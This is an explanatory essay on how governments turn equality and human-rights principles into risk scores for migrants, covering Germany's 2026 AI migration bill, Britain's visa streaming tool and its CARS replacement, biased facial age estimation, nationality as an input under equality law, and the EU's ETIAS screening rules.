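# Turning Equality and Human Rights into Scores in Automated Decisions about Migrants

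## Scores about migrants and the principles meant to govern them

Many governments use software to grade migrants' cases, and the grade, which may be a number or a colour, affects how closely an official examines each one. The software may grade visa applications, couples' notices of marriage, benefit claims or the files of people the state could deport. These governments generally say that they respect equality and human rights. That is hard to check, because equality and human rights are legal and moral ideas, while the software ranks cases using recorded facts about people.

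Ama, an invented applicant, is a 27-year-old nurse in Accra who wants a visitor visa for her sister's wedding in Europe. She fills in a form, uploads bank statements and a letter from her employer, and pays the fee. Before any officer opens the file, software marks it green, amber or red. That mark is a *score*, a number or grade that a system gives a person or case and that affects how officials treat them. Britain's Home Office ran a visa tool with these three colours until 2020.

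The outcome that a score predicts is its *target*. Here the ministry wants to know whether Ama will overstay her visa. She has not travelled yet, so the developers search each past applicant's file for a record that can count as evidence of overstaying. That record is the *label*. Reliable exit records would make a fairly direct label. A ministry without them may instead use whether an officer refused the applicant, and the software then learns to predict officers' decisions rather than whether travellers overstayed.

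*Inputs* are the information about Ama that the system uses to calculate her score, such as her age, job, savings and earlier trips. If the ministry deletes nationality from the list, her surname, her university and the consulate where she applied will together still reveal her country almost perfectly. A *proxy* is an input like these, which varies closely enough with nationality or ethnicity to stand in for it.

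A case goes for closer checks if its score is above the *threshold*. If the software puts Ama's chance of overstaying at 31 per cent and the threshold is 30, she joins the slow queue, while an applicant at 29 per cent gets a quick check. Sorting cases into tracks with more or less scrutiny before an official decides is called *triage*. Although nobody has legally decided anything about Ama yet, she may face extra questions and a delay, and the wedding may be over before the officer finishes. Many people in the slow queue will have done nothing to deserve it. For example, if 4 of every 100 applicants would overstay, and the threshold picks out 20 applicants, including 3 of those 4, the other 17 would have gone home on time.

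### Where governments use such scores

By late 2026 governments had built or tried scores at most stages of a migrant's dealings with the state:

- Visas: the Dutch foreign ministry has software that rates applications by nationality and gender, among other things, as the refugee-rights organisation Pro Asyl pointed out in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), a comment on German plans.
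- Travel authorisation: the EU designed ETIAS, its pre-travel check for visitors who need no visa, to compare applicants with risk indicators, and scheduled the launch for the last quarter of 2026.
- Marriage: Britain's Home Office has graded couples who give notice to marry when one partner lacks settled status, in order to choose which ones to investigate as possible shams.
- Enforcement: the Home Office also has a tool called IPIC, which recommends to caseworkers which people without permission to stay they should deal with first.
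- Welfare: Denmark's benefits agency picks claimants for fraud checks with statistical models, and Amnesty International reported in 2024 that one model used ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.
- Refugee placement: the GeoMatch algorithm estimates where in a country a refugee has the best prospects. The Dutch version stopped during its pilot phase, according to Welfens, Flesch and Quante (2026), in *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns*.

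Unlike the other scores, a high placement score is a reason to offer help rather than grounds for suspicion. It still affects where a person will live, so it raises the same questions about equality.

### Germany's 2026 bill

The newest example is German. Germany's asylum office, the BAMF, has used software since 2017 that guesses an asylum seeker's origin from a voice sample. The foreign ministry, the Auswärtiges Amt (2025), drew up plans with the interior ministry for AI in visa work and wanted parliament to pass a law by the summer break of 2026. But the cabinet did not adopt the bill, the KI-Migrationsverwaltungsgesetz (AI Migration Administration Act), until 29 July. The Bundestag scheduled an expert hearing for 23 November (*Anhörung zum KI-Migrationsverwaltungsgesetz*). Three days later, Köver and Biselli (2026) reported in *Automatisiert ins Risiko* that the Bundestag was still debating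 the bill.

The bill would let asylum, visa and residence authorities train, validate and test AI systems on personal data from their own files. They could also run "Verfahrensmonitoring" (procedural monitoring), in which software analyses completed cases for patterns in how officials decided them. Finally, they could automatically compare a claim in an application with public material on the internet if an official has concrete reasons to doubt it.

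The explanatory part of the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), which the federal government sent to the upper house on 14 August, describes most of the parts of a score without calling it one. The government wants developers to teach the AI under which conditions an official should decide an asylum claim, and to have it take in the past practice of granting and refusing. Past decisions would thus serve as labels. The government also defends keeping real names in the training data because first names and surnames can reveal regional or social origin and religion. This comes close to describing names as proxies, and the government presents it as a reason to use them. Findings from monitoring should also be used to triage later applications by informing the "Prüfungsintensität", the intensity with which officials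 examine them.

The government would like to use monitoring to find out, among other things, whether officials refuse people with certain characteristics especially often and whether people with certain names typically come from a certain region. To Köver and Biselli, this looks like a way to sort applications into simple ones and ones that need closer checking.

The bill forbids authorities to use monitoring results for profiling, which in EU data protection law means the automated evaluation of personal aspects of an individual. On one reading the two provisions fit together: the software finds a pattern about a group (say, forged degrees from one university), and a manager writes an instruction based on it. Ama would still land in the slow queue, even though no machine had graded her individually. The ban also affects how the software is classified under the EU's AI Act. Under Article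 6(3), which the government cites, software that merely detects patterns in past decisions can be exempt from the "high-risk" category and the duties that come with it, but not if it profiles people.

On equality, the authorities must ensure that "diskriminierende Algorithmen" (discriminatory algorithms) neither develop nor are used. Welfens and colleagues object that the bill doesn't specify how to ensure this. The planned evaluation, due at least every five years, has the same gap. The government lists the avoidance of discriminatory algorithms among the things evaluators should check, but the success criteria it names are faster processing, weaknesses found in current practice, and data protection. It presents these criteria as incomplete, so evaluators could add a test for discrimination, but so far nobody has specified which test they should use.

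Some of the government's case is sound. In *Lieber schlecht als recht*, a critical legal commentary, Priebe and Känner (2026) accept that the migration offices are short of resources, though they conclude that the bill breaks its own promise of a legally secure framework. Monitoring could also expose officers who refuse one group more readily than another, and the government mentions the study of discrimination patterns as a possible benefit. The premise of ever-rising caseloads is weaker. Welfens and colleagues note that first-time asylum applications fell from 330,000 in 2023 to roughly 130,000 in 2025, although these figures leave out visas and residence permits. In *Dutzende Organisationen warnen vor KI bei Migrationsverfahren*, Reuter (2026) reported that dozens of organisations warned against the bill in mid-November and criticised its provisions on data protection, evaluation and transparency.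 The government says in the bill that it did not need to involve interest groups because the law has no outside effect, which treats how closely an official examines a file as an internal matter.

### Four kinds of framework

Officials who use a score like Ama's can appeal to four kinds of text, which differ greatly in what they require.

Voluntary ethics principles are the least demanding. In the OECD's AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, governments agreed that people who build or run AI should "respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic and human-centred values". An official who takes this seriously will look for ways the tool could harm people and try to prevent that harm, but ignoring the principles breaks no law, and Ama cannot enforce them in court.

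Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires governments to secure the Convention's rights "without discrimination on any ground", and its list of examples includes national origin. The article applies only in combination with another Convention right, such as respect for family life. Where it applies, an official who treats one group worse needs an objective and reasonable justification, which the government must be able to defend before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In M.N. and Others v Belgium (2020), the court held that a Syrian family who applied for visas at an embassy abroad did not fall within Belgium's jurisdiction, which leaves a serious gap in protection for visa applicants. An applicant's husband or wife who already lives in Belgium would have a stronger claim than the applicant.

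Equality law affects an office's daily work more directly. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, public authorities must "have due regard to the need to" eliminate discrimination, so officials must consider unequal effects before they adopt a tool and while they use it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software had a racial or sex bias. Pointing to a lack of evidence of bias did not satisfy the duty.

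Equality law also supplies the two main concepts of discrimination. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a characteristic that the law protects, as when the tool adds points to Ama's risk score because she is Ghanaian. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A rule that adds points for savings below €5,000 does not mention nationality, but it will raise the scores of far more applicants from poorer countries. In Britain a minister can authorise officials to distinguish between nationalities in immigration work, so even direct discrimination may be lawful there. A neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group is justified if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

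*Proportionality* is the legal test of whether a measure serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires. Courts usually ask whether the measure helps to reach the aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the gain justifies the burden on the people affected. The German bill illustrates the second question. The government concedes that training AI on heavily altered data would be milder than training it on real files, but argues that this might not give usable results and so would not serve the purpose equally well. That is a factual claim about performance, which could be tested.

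The fourth kind is binding rules about administration or AI. Canada's federal departments, for example, must complete an impact questionnaire before they launch an automated decision system. Article 10(3) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training data that are "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". An authority that builds its own visa software would have to examine its data for errors, gaps and bias, though the July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed these duties until December 2027. The German government's bill quotes the Article 10(3) clause without "to the best extent possible", which commits the government to more than the law requires. Even the softer standard may be hard to meet. Welfens and colleagues report a warning from the German Association for Data Protection that Germany's central register of foreigners, which draws on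 largely the same sources as the likely training data, has significant accuracy problems.

### From an idea to a measurement

All four kinds of text use words like equality, risk and discrimination, but a computer needs something it can count. To *operationalise* a principle is to turn it into something people can measure or check. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the most useful account of what goes wrong in this step, drawing on methods that psychologists and political scientists have used for decades.

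They start from *constructs*, ideas that no one can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, the effectiveness of a teacher or the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A researcher has to infer a construct from things that are observable, and every such inference rests on assumptions. Even height involves some, such as whether shoes count. For repeated measurements Jacobs and Wallach write the simplest model as

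ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height, ĥₙ is the nth measurement and εₙ is the error in it. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements closes in on the truth. If they do not, it won't. On dating websites men exaggerate their height more often than women and by more, so the error depends on gender, and a million extra profiles would leave the average just as wrong.

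The same applies to visa labels. The measurement is an officer's refusal, and the true value is whether the person would have overstayed. If officers refuse Ghanaians more readily than equally reliable Canadians, the error depends on nationality, and training the software on more old files only makes it reproduce the officers' bias more precisely.

*Construct validity* concerns whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree that has to be argued for with several sorts of evidence. Two of their examples apply almost directly to migration. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to grade defendants, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so it counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Hospital software in the United States chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost,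 which depends both on how ill they are and on whether they can get to a doctor. In one such system only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black, and researchers found that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Similarly, the refusal of a migrant's application depends on both the applicant and the officer who decides it.

They warn that agreement between two measures shows little if both rest on the same bad assumption. This matters for governments that report high accuracy. If a visa tool matches officers' decisions nine times out of ten, it decides much as the officers do, but they may have been wrong about who would overstay. Only evidence from outside the refusal records can show whether they were right.

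*Reliability*, which comes before validity, means that the same person gets the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Britain's Universal Credit benefit failed this test. The system totalled a claimant's wages over a one-month window, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose money. Repeating the calculation with the window moved by a few days would have exposed the fault.

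*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) develops the same framework with an example from hiring. An employer who uses past salary to measure the quality of an employee builds existing pay gaps between men and women into the definition of quality. This follows from the choice of label, even if nobody intends it. In this literature, "proxy" often means anything that stands in for what one wants to measure, as salary does for quality here, and not only a stand-in for nationality.

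Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold different and sometimes incompatible views of what it is. They argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes about values, expressed in mathematics that the people affected cannot easily follow.

### Whether principles can settle design choices

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, made a related point in his 2019 article "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI". Many AI ethics codes had by then converged on a short list of principles much like those of medical ethics, but he thought these could not work as they do in medicine, for four reasons. Doctors share an aim with their patients and owe them duties, while AI developers may answer to other interests. He also thought AI development lacked medicine's long professional history, which has shaped standards of good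 conduct, its proven methods for turning principles into practice, and its means of holding people accountable, since doctors who fail can be struck off or sued. Mittelstadt added that broad agreement on a word like "fairness" can hide deep disagreement about what it requires.

His first reason applies especially to border control. A ministry that grades Ama does not work for her, and its aim of catching overstayers may conflict with her interests. Her case also illustrates the last point. One developer might delete nationality from the inputs out of a commitment to fairness, while another, equally committed, keeps it to check whether the tool wrongly flags Ghanaians more often than Canadians. Both can cite the same principle, but it doesn't determine which approach the ministry should follow.

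Defenders of principles can reply that they were never meant to settle particular cases alone. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* supplied the model from medicine, held that general principles need "specification" into narrower rules before they can guide a particular case, and that people must weigh them when they conflict. On that view, the lack of a threshold for visa checks is not a failure of the equality principle. Elizabeth Seger, in a 2022 defence of AI principles, conceded that they are a poor starting point for detailed design rules, but argued that they are valuable because they influence the culture of the organisations that adopt them.

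The reply is right about what principles are for, but it depends on somebody writing the narrower rules. The German bill is an awkward case for it because the duty to avoid discriminatory algorithms would be binding law, one level below any ethics code, yet it is still about as general as the principle it enforces. Making a principle binding gives Ama grounds to sue, but it does not specify what the developer should calculate. A judge would have to work that out afterwards, if a case ever reached one.

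The narrower rules have to cover a series of choices, each of which limits what the next can achieve. The ministry begins with a principle, such as that nobody should fare worse because of nationality. It picks a target and a label, and if the label is a refusal, this choice brings old decisions into the tool. It picks inputs, some of which will indirectly reveal nationality. It needs a measure of equality, which means deciding which groups' errors to compare. Someone in the ministry then writes an assessment of the harm the tool could do, usually before it has graded anyone. Finally, an officer opens Ama's file, sees that it is red, and has to make up their own mind about her.

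## What the score predicts

An officer who decides on a British visitor visa has to answer questions about one person. In *An inspection of visit visa operations*, David Neal (2023), then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, summarises the rules. The applicant must show that she will leave at the end of her visit, will not end up living in Britain through back-to-back trips, will do only what visitors may do, and can pay her way without working or claiming benefits. The officer decides on the balance of probabilities, so each point has to be more likely than not.

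Most of this concerns the future, and old files rarely show what applicants went on to do. If an officer refused somebody in 2019, nobody will find out whether she would have gone home. But every closed file records a decision, so refusals are a tempting label. The legal question is what this applicant will do, whereas a score built on refusals estimates what officials did with similar people. The temptation exists outside Britain too. Amsterdam's welfare model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", and the EU's rules for ETIAS include refusal statistics among the sources of its risk indicators.

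### The streaming tool

The Home Office introduced its visa "streaming tool" in 2015. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) describes the court case that ended it. The software graded each application red, amber or green. Caseworkers had to spend more time on red applications and justify any approval to a more senior officer. Because approvals needed this extra justification, busy officers had a small reason to refuse.

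The Home Office never disclosed how the tool weighted its inputs, but it admitted that nationality was one of them. The department kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and an applicant from a listed country automatically got a red grade. For everyone else, nationality could still combine with other factors to produce a red or amber grade.

Officers approved around 99.5 per cent of green applications and 48.59 per cent of red ones. The tool may have been good at finding weak applications, or officers may have taken the colour as a hint. The approval rates can't show which, because officers had already seen the colour when they decided. There is some evidence that the colour influenced them. An inspection in 2017 warned that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool", and years later a Home Office manager told Neal's inspectors that "under the old system, red was refuse and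 green was issue".

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaigning charity, took the Home Office to court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. British equality law treats nationality as part of race, but a minister had authorised officials to give some nationalities a "more rigorous examination". The Home Office relied on this authorisation in its defence, arguing that the tool only allocated work by showing how closely a caseworker should look at each file. Foxglove replied that the colours had influenced the decisions themselves, which the minister had not authorised. It also argued that the Home Office had skipped a compulsory data protection assessment and had compiled the list irrationally.

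The irrationality argument matters most here. A nationality could go on the list if officials had recorded many "adverse events" for it, including overstaying, illegal working and refused visa applications. Being on the list made a nationality's files red, red files led to more refusals, and those refusals kept the nationality on the list.

On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote to Foxglove that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, and that nationality would not count in the meantime. They denied that the tool was discriminatory. The case ended there, so no judge ruled on the equality claim or the loop.

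### How a refusal list sustains itself

A table of nationalities is enough to create the loop, if someone updates it from refusal statistics. The streaming tool did not use AI, according to a minister's 2024 answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024).

This example of the loop uses invented numbers. Nationalities A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom are ineligible. A is on the list, so its applicants get close checks, in which officers refuse 90 per cent of the ineligible and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the eligible. B's applicants get light checks, in which officers refuse 40 per cent of the ineligible and 1 per cent of the eligible.

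| | A (on the list) | B (off the list) |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants refused | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Eligible applicants refused | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| All refusals | 135 | 49 |
| Refusal rate | 13.5% | 4.9% |

Suppose the ministry lists every nationality with a refusal rate above 10 per cent. A stays on the list and B stays off it, and this repeats every year. If the ministry had happened to list B first, B would have stayed on it instead.

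The list catches no more ineligible applicants than random selection would, though it will look successful to the ministry because the checks produce nearly three times as many refusals where the list directs them. If officers had picked 500 people at random from each nationality for close checks, they would have refused the same total of 130 ineligible applicants and wrongly refused the same total of 54 eligible ones. The difference is that 45 of the 54 wrongly refused people come from A when officers use the list, instead of 27 from each nationality.

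Nationalities may well differ in their share of ineligible applicants, but refusal rates are a poor way to measure this. With the figures above, A leaves the list only once it has fewer than 59 ineligible applicants per 1,000, while B could have 230 and still stay off. So B could be almost four times as risky as A and still get the lighter checks.

The real loop was probably weaker than this, because refusals were only one kind of adverse event. A nationality with few refusals could still join the list if it had many recorded overstayers. How much weaker the loop was depends on the share of adverse events that were refusals.

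### The replacement

The Home Office's first replacement, in August 2020, dropped nationality. Staff checked each application form for four "person-centric attributes", the Home Office's term for facts about the individual:

- the applicant had travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in the European Economic Area or the Schengen zone, in the past five years
- the trip would cost them no more than 10 per cent of their annual income
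- they or their sponsor had been in work for the past two years
- they planned to stay for less than a month

An application that met three of the four criteria was "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. The rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one. If Ama had applied to Britain that autumn, with a steady job and a two-week trip, she would have met two of the criteria. She would have missed the income criterion if she earned the equivalent of £4,000 a year and the trip cost £900, and the travel criterion as a first-time traveller.

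The new tool grades how hard an application is to decide, whereas the old one graded how risky the applicant was. The attributes also bear some relation to the visa rules, since officers have to consider money, work and past compliance anyway. Part of the new target is easy to check, because junior officers send a file up if it turns out to be harder than expected. Of the roughly 3,600 applications that arrived on 1 November 2022 and started as non-complex, they sent up 529, about one in seven. Those figures don't measure the opposite error, where the tool marks a simple application as complex and it merely waits longer.

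The Home Office resumed using nationality in October 2021, again under a minister's authorisation. The next month it automated most of the sorting and named the system the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). By the end of 2022 CARS contained 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications straight to the complex queue. Most were quite specific. One broad profile included everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain centre, because about 6 per cent of people who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. Whether someone claims asylum is at least independent of what visa officers think, but about 94 per cent of the people who matched had not claimed it.

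Neal's report was largely favourable. Inspectors looked at 100 applications and found that CARS had sorted 96 correctly. In another three, they agreed with the initial sorting but thought staff should then have moved the file. They were satisfied, on balance, that the Home Office was paying due regard to equality, and they concluded that it had "designed out" the streaming tool's ethical problems.

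The 96 per cent figure mostly shows that the system applied its criteria as written, which is closer to what Jacobs and Wallach call reliability than to validity. Whether the criteria pick out the right people is a separate question, which 100 files could hardly have settled.

The evidence on confirmation bias is mixed but better than for the old tool. In 81 of the 100 files, the inspectors saw no sign that the sorting had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that they had taken it into account, though staff explained this as a standard phrase. Several officers said they never looked at the result. The queue can still affect the outcome without anyone being biased, because junior officers may not refuse an application. A non-complex file therefore needs a second official before it can be refused, whereas a complex file needs only one.

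The queue affects waiting times. Of the applications from 1 November 2022, officers decided 92 per cent of the non-complex ones within 15 working days but only 50 per cent of the complex ones, although both groups paid the same fee. In its equality assessments, the Home Office had predicted "minimal" effects on service, which Neal did not think reasonable. Half of the ten assessments that inspectors sampled took statistics from Wikipedia. At one office, staff had to refer every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, although no policy required this and the inspectors could not establish a legal basis for it.

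The loop also remains in a narrower form. A nationality now gets onto the authorised list through statistics on asylum claims or on refusals under two paragraphs of the immigration rules that deal with false documents and deception. Such a refusal is harder to reach than an ordinary one, since an officer needs grounds to think something in the application is false. But officers find forgeries where they look for them. In one week the Croydon office identified 80 to 100 forgeries among the files that CARS had sent for extra checks. Finding them is a point in the system's favour, but it also adds to the refusals that keep a nationality listed, while a forged bank statement from an unlisted country is more likely to go unnoticed.

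None of Neal's five recommendations addressed this. He asked the Home Office to say whether its "interim" system was permanent, review its profiles and equality assessments on time, make sure the system could take in new immigration risks, stop unofficial local checks, and supervise work quality better. The Home Office (2023) accepted all five. It made CARS permanent, reviewed the profiles and decided that none needed changing.

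The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023) sets out the current rules for visitors, which date from April 2023. The system first looks for a match with a risk profile, or with data such as phone numbers from earlier frauds, and sends any match to the complex queue. It then looks for a single strong indicator in either direction, such as a criminal record or a history of compliant travel. If it finds neither, it checks for nine weaker attributes, and an applicant needs at least three, including one that officials can verify easily, to be classed as non-complex. The Home Office insists that this is neither automated decision-making nor machine learning.

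The method has since spread to other visas. Staff have used a version for students since August 2023, under UK Visas and Immigration's *Complexity application routing solution* (2023). In April 2025 the Home Office issued a version for marriage and family visas and another for refugees' relatives.

### Estimating age from a face

Age is a different kind of target. Whether a young asylum seeker is 17 or 19 doesn't depend on what an official believes or what software predicts, so a score with a target like this can avoid the loop.

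Britain plans to use software that estimates age from a photograph to help immigration officers at the border decide whether to treat someone without papers who says they are a child as one. Officers may treat the person as an adult only if two of them independently think that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone significantly over 18. According to the Home Office's public guide *Facial age estimation* (2026), officers will be able to compare their judgement with the software's estimate. The developers train the software on very large numbers of photos of people whose ages they already know. The Home Office is testing it during 2026 and wants it at the border in 2027. A minister had first hoped to have it in use during 2026, according to EIN, an immigration law information service.

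Because ages are facts, it is possible to count the errors, and the Home Office did. It refused to release the results, but Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the internal report of April 2025 and published the main findings in *Asylum by Algorithm*. As the newsroom's account of its methods explains, officials ran seven companies' algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence permit photos. The results for the best supplier were:

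- the software put the average 17-year-old at over 18
- it did worse on female faces than on male ones
- for men and boys from Sub-Saharan Africa the average error was double that for other groups
- for girls under 18 from Sub-Saharan Africa the average error was 4.6 years, so a 14-year-old could come out as an adult

People from Sub-Saharan Africa also made up 36 per cent of those whose age officials questioned in 2025, according to government data in a news story that Newswav republished as *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed*. The software therefore performs worst on the largest group it would be used on.

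It is unclear whether the best supplier was Cognitec, the German company that later won the contract, so Lighthouse Reports also analysed Cognitec's results in tests by NIST, the American standards institute. Cognitec's software classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults on photos taken at the US border, and more than a third on better photos from immigration offices. Across NIST's datasets, it classed over half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, compared with less than a quarter of Eastern European ones.

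These figures assume a cut-off of exactly 18, but it could be higher. Shops that check ages often set a "challenge age" of 25 and ask anyone who looks younger for proof, and the Home Office's guide suggests that a similar margin could apply at the border. A higher cut-off would mean the software classed fewer children as adults and more adults as children. The risk to West African children would also fall, but proportionally less than for others. With a cut-off of 18 they are more than twice as likely as Eastern European children to be classed as adults, and with a cut-off of 24 they are more than ten times as likely.

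Human Rights Watch and 62 other organisations want the Home Office to drop the plan. Their main objections, set out in an open letter in Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026), are that the software is biased against women and people of colour and that it is least useful between the ages of 16 and 18, where the Home Office itself gives an error of around 2.5 years for even the best systems. They also object that children who have been through violence, hunger and a sea crossing look older than other children of their age. The groups complained, too, that the Home Office had published neither its test results nor its impact assessments. In October 2026 Foxglove was still demanding the assessments on its campaign page, *Email Shabana Mahmood*.

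The government answers that officers will still decide, using the estimate as only one more piece of information and treating people as children in uncertain cases. It also says the method is cheaper and less intrusive than X-rays, and it has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the trials. A researcher at Human Rights Watch told Lighthouse Reports that leaving the decision to officers is little reassurance, since people tend to trust a computer over their own judgement.

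The better argument for the software is that officers do badly without it. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) cites an official inspection of 100 initial age decisions. Local authorities later assessed 29 of the people whom officers had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. These cases don't give an error rate for all decisions, because obvious adults are unlikely to have reached a local authority. But the result is bad, and a mediocre tool might improve on it. Jha objects to using the tool for the first decision, which is made before a social worker or usually a lawyer is involved, can't be appealed, and determines whether the person enters the asylum system as a child or as an adult.

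A trial in which officers judge the same young arrivals with and without the software would settle a good part of this argument. The Home Office's guide contains no such comparison. It would be hard to run because most people whose age is disputed have no documents, so their true ages are not on record. The April 2025 test included only around 500 people with photos from their first encounter with officials. Those photos were so much worse than later ones that the testers could not tell whether poor results came from the pictures or from the strain of the journey. Using officers' own decisions in place of the missing ages would bring back the problem of the visa tool.

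### What a sounder label would need

For visas, the nearest equivalent of a birth date is whether the visitor left on time. The Home Office's guidance already tells offices to check a random sample of at least 10 per cent of the people who receive a visitor visa every month, and recommends exit records as the quickest method.

Exit records cover only the people whom officers let in, so a label built on them still depends on how closely officers checked each group. In the invented example, if all the ineligible people who get a visa overstay and nobody else does, close checks let in 10 overstayers from A among 865 visas, or 1.2 per cent. Light checks let in 60 from B among 951 visas, or 6.3 per cent. A list built on overstaying would therefore take A off and put B on, then swap them back the next year, although the two groups of applicants are identical.

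The remedy is to choose some people for close checks at random. If officers closely check 200 people chosen by lot from each nationality, whatever their grade, they will refuse 27 from A and 27 from B, and the supposed difference disappears. This works only if officers make the same mistakes with both groups. To test that, a second officer could decide a sample of the files again without seeing the first decision or the grade. Home Office reviewers already look at a tenth of decisions, though inspectors had concerns about the quality of the review in two of the 16 reviewed files in Neal's sample.

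Refused applicants are harder to study, since an officer can't issue a visa to someone who fails the rules just to see what happens. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved the same problem in a 2018 study of bail in New York. Some judges released many more defendants than others, and the courts assigned cases more or less at random. The lenient judges' records therefore showed what some defendants did after release when stricter judges would have jailed them. Visa offices also have strict and lenient officers, and could learn something similar if they assigned files within each queue at random.

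Random checks can catch fewer ineligible applicants than checks targeted by nationality. In the invented example they catch just as many, because nationality doesn't predict eligibility there. If applicants from A really were ineligible more often, the time spent closely checking applicants from B could have caught more people from A. A ministry that is confident in its list will resent that, but without random checks it has no good way of knowing whether its confidence is justified.

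## Nationality, language and other inputs that stand in for origin

A ministry could use random checks to find out whether applicants from one country are ineligible more often than applicants from another. Whether officials may act on the difference is a legal question, and immigration law and equality law suggest different answers. Immigration law consists largely of rules that depend on nationality. Ama needs a visa because the EU put Ghana on its list of countries whose citizens need one, while Serbians and Canadians can visit without one. But equality law normally forbids public bodies to treat people worse because of their nationality, and it is stricter about ethnic origin, which can often be inferred from a passport.

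### How far the law lets officials use nationality

The Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race under section 9, but an exception for immigration work allowed ministers to authorise the use of nationality in Britain's visa tools. The exception applies if a minister acts personally, or if an official follows an authorisation given by a minister or an immigration law. It also covers ethnic or national origins, but not colour. Ministers gave similar authorisations before the Act. The Home Office's *Immigration Directorate Instructions, Chapter 1, Section 11, Annex EE*, lists one from 2001 that let the Home Secretary give priority to asylum claims from a particular nationality. A later authorisation, the Home Office's *Equality (Transit Visa, Entry Clearance, Leave to Enter, Examination of Passengers* (2011), covers visas, border checks and removals.

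Without an authorisation, the ordinary law applies strictly. In 2001 British immigration officers at Prague airport questioned Roma passengers longer and more suspiciously than other Czechs, because many Roma claimed asylum when they reached Britain. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that this was direct race discrimination. Lady Hale noted that officers were about 400 times as likely to turn away a Roma passenger. The officers' generalisation may well have been accurate, but she held that this was no defence, because the law entitles each person to be treated as an individual. Every risk score relies on such generalisations, so a score that uses nationality to send people for closer checks needs an authorisation, however well nationality predicts the target.

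The Home Secretary can also write nationality directly into the Immigration Rules. In March 2026 she made nationals of Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan ineligible for student visas. Seven women with university offers, some from Oxford, challenged this in the High Court and lost in August (*R (Sadat & others) -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2026). They criticised the "conversion rate" that the Home Secretary used to choose the four countries. It divides the number of asylum claims that former student visa holders of a nationality made in a period by the number of student visas issued to that nationality in the same period, so the people who claimed may not be the people who got those visas. Suppose 1,000 students from one country get visas in the first year and 200 in the second. If 100 of the first group claim asylum in the second year, the rate for that year is 50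 per cent, although only one in ten of them claimed. The court accepted that the rate did not measure the exact share of visa holders who claim asylum, but held that it was a reasonable enough indication for a temporary measure. It also rejected the discrimination argument, which concerned women rather than nationality.

Governments have a fair point when they defend nationality as an input. If a state may require a visa from every Ghanaian, it is hard to see why it should not be allowed to examine some of them more closely. However, the visa list is public, so people can hold lawmakers to account for it, whereas ministries usually keep their risk profiles secret. A profile also affects the stage at which an officer is supposed to consider each applicant's own circumstances.

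International law tries to separate citizenship from origin. The UN's 1965 convention on racial discrimination bans distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin, but exempts distinctions that a state makes between citizens and non-citizens. Qatar brought a case under the convention after the United Arab Emirates ordered Qataris to leave in 2017. In 2021 the International Court of Justice held that "national origin" in the convention does not cover a person's current nationality. The UN committee that monitors the convention is less permissive, and holds that different treatment by citizenship must still have a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it.

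Nationality and ethnic origin are hard to separate because rules about citizenship can sort people by ancestry. Denmark used to make family reunion easier for anyone who had been a Danish citizen for at least 28 years. People born Danish met this condition at 28, whereas someone who became Danish at 30 had to wait until 58. In Biao v Denmark (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found that the rule, which did not mention ethnicity, indirectly discriminated on grounds of ethnic origin.

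### The permitted and forbidden inputs of ETIAS

In the rules for ETIAS, the EU's pre-travel check, lawmakers tried to draw this line input by input. Article 33 of the 2018 regulation, which opens the chapter *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*, openly calls the software "an algorithm enabling profiling". The process has four steps:

1. The European Commission defines the risks (illegal immigration, security and epidemics) from statistics and evidence. The statistics include "abnormal rates" of overstaying or of refusals at the border for a group of travellers, abnormal rates of refused ETIAS applications, and correlations between answers on the form and later overstaying or refusal. Governments can add evidence of their own.
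2. The Commission specifies the particular risks and reviews them at least every six months.
3. The ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, turns the risks into indicators, each of which combines several pieces of data. It must assess the indicators before using them and evaluate them afterwards.
4. Software compares every application with the indicators. If one matches, an official in a member state has to examine the application individually and may not refuse it just because of the match.

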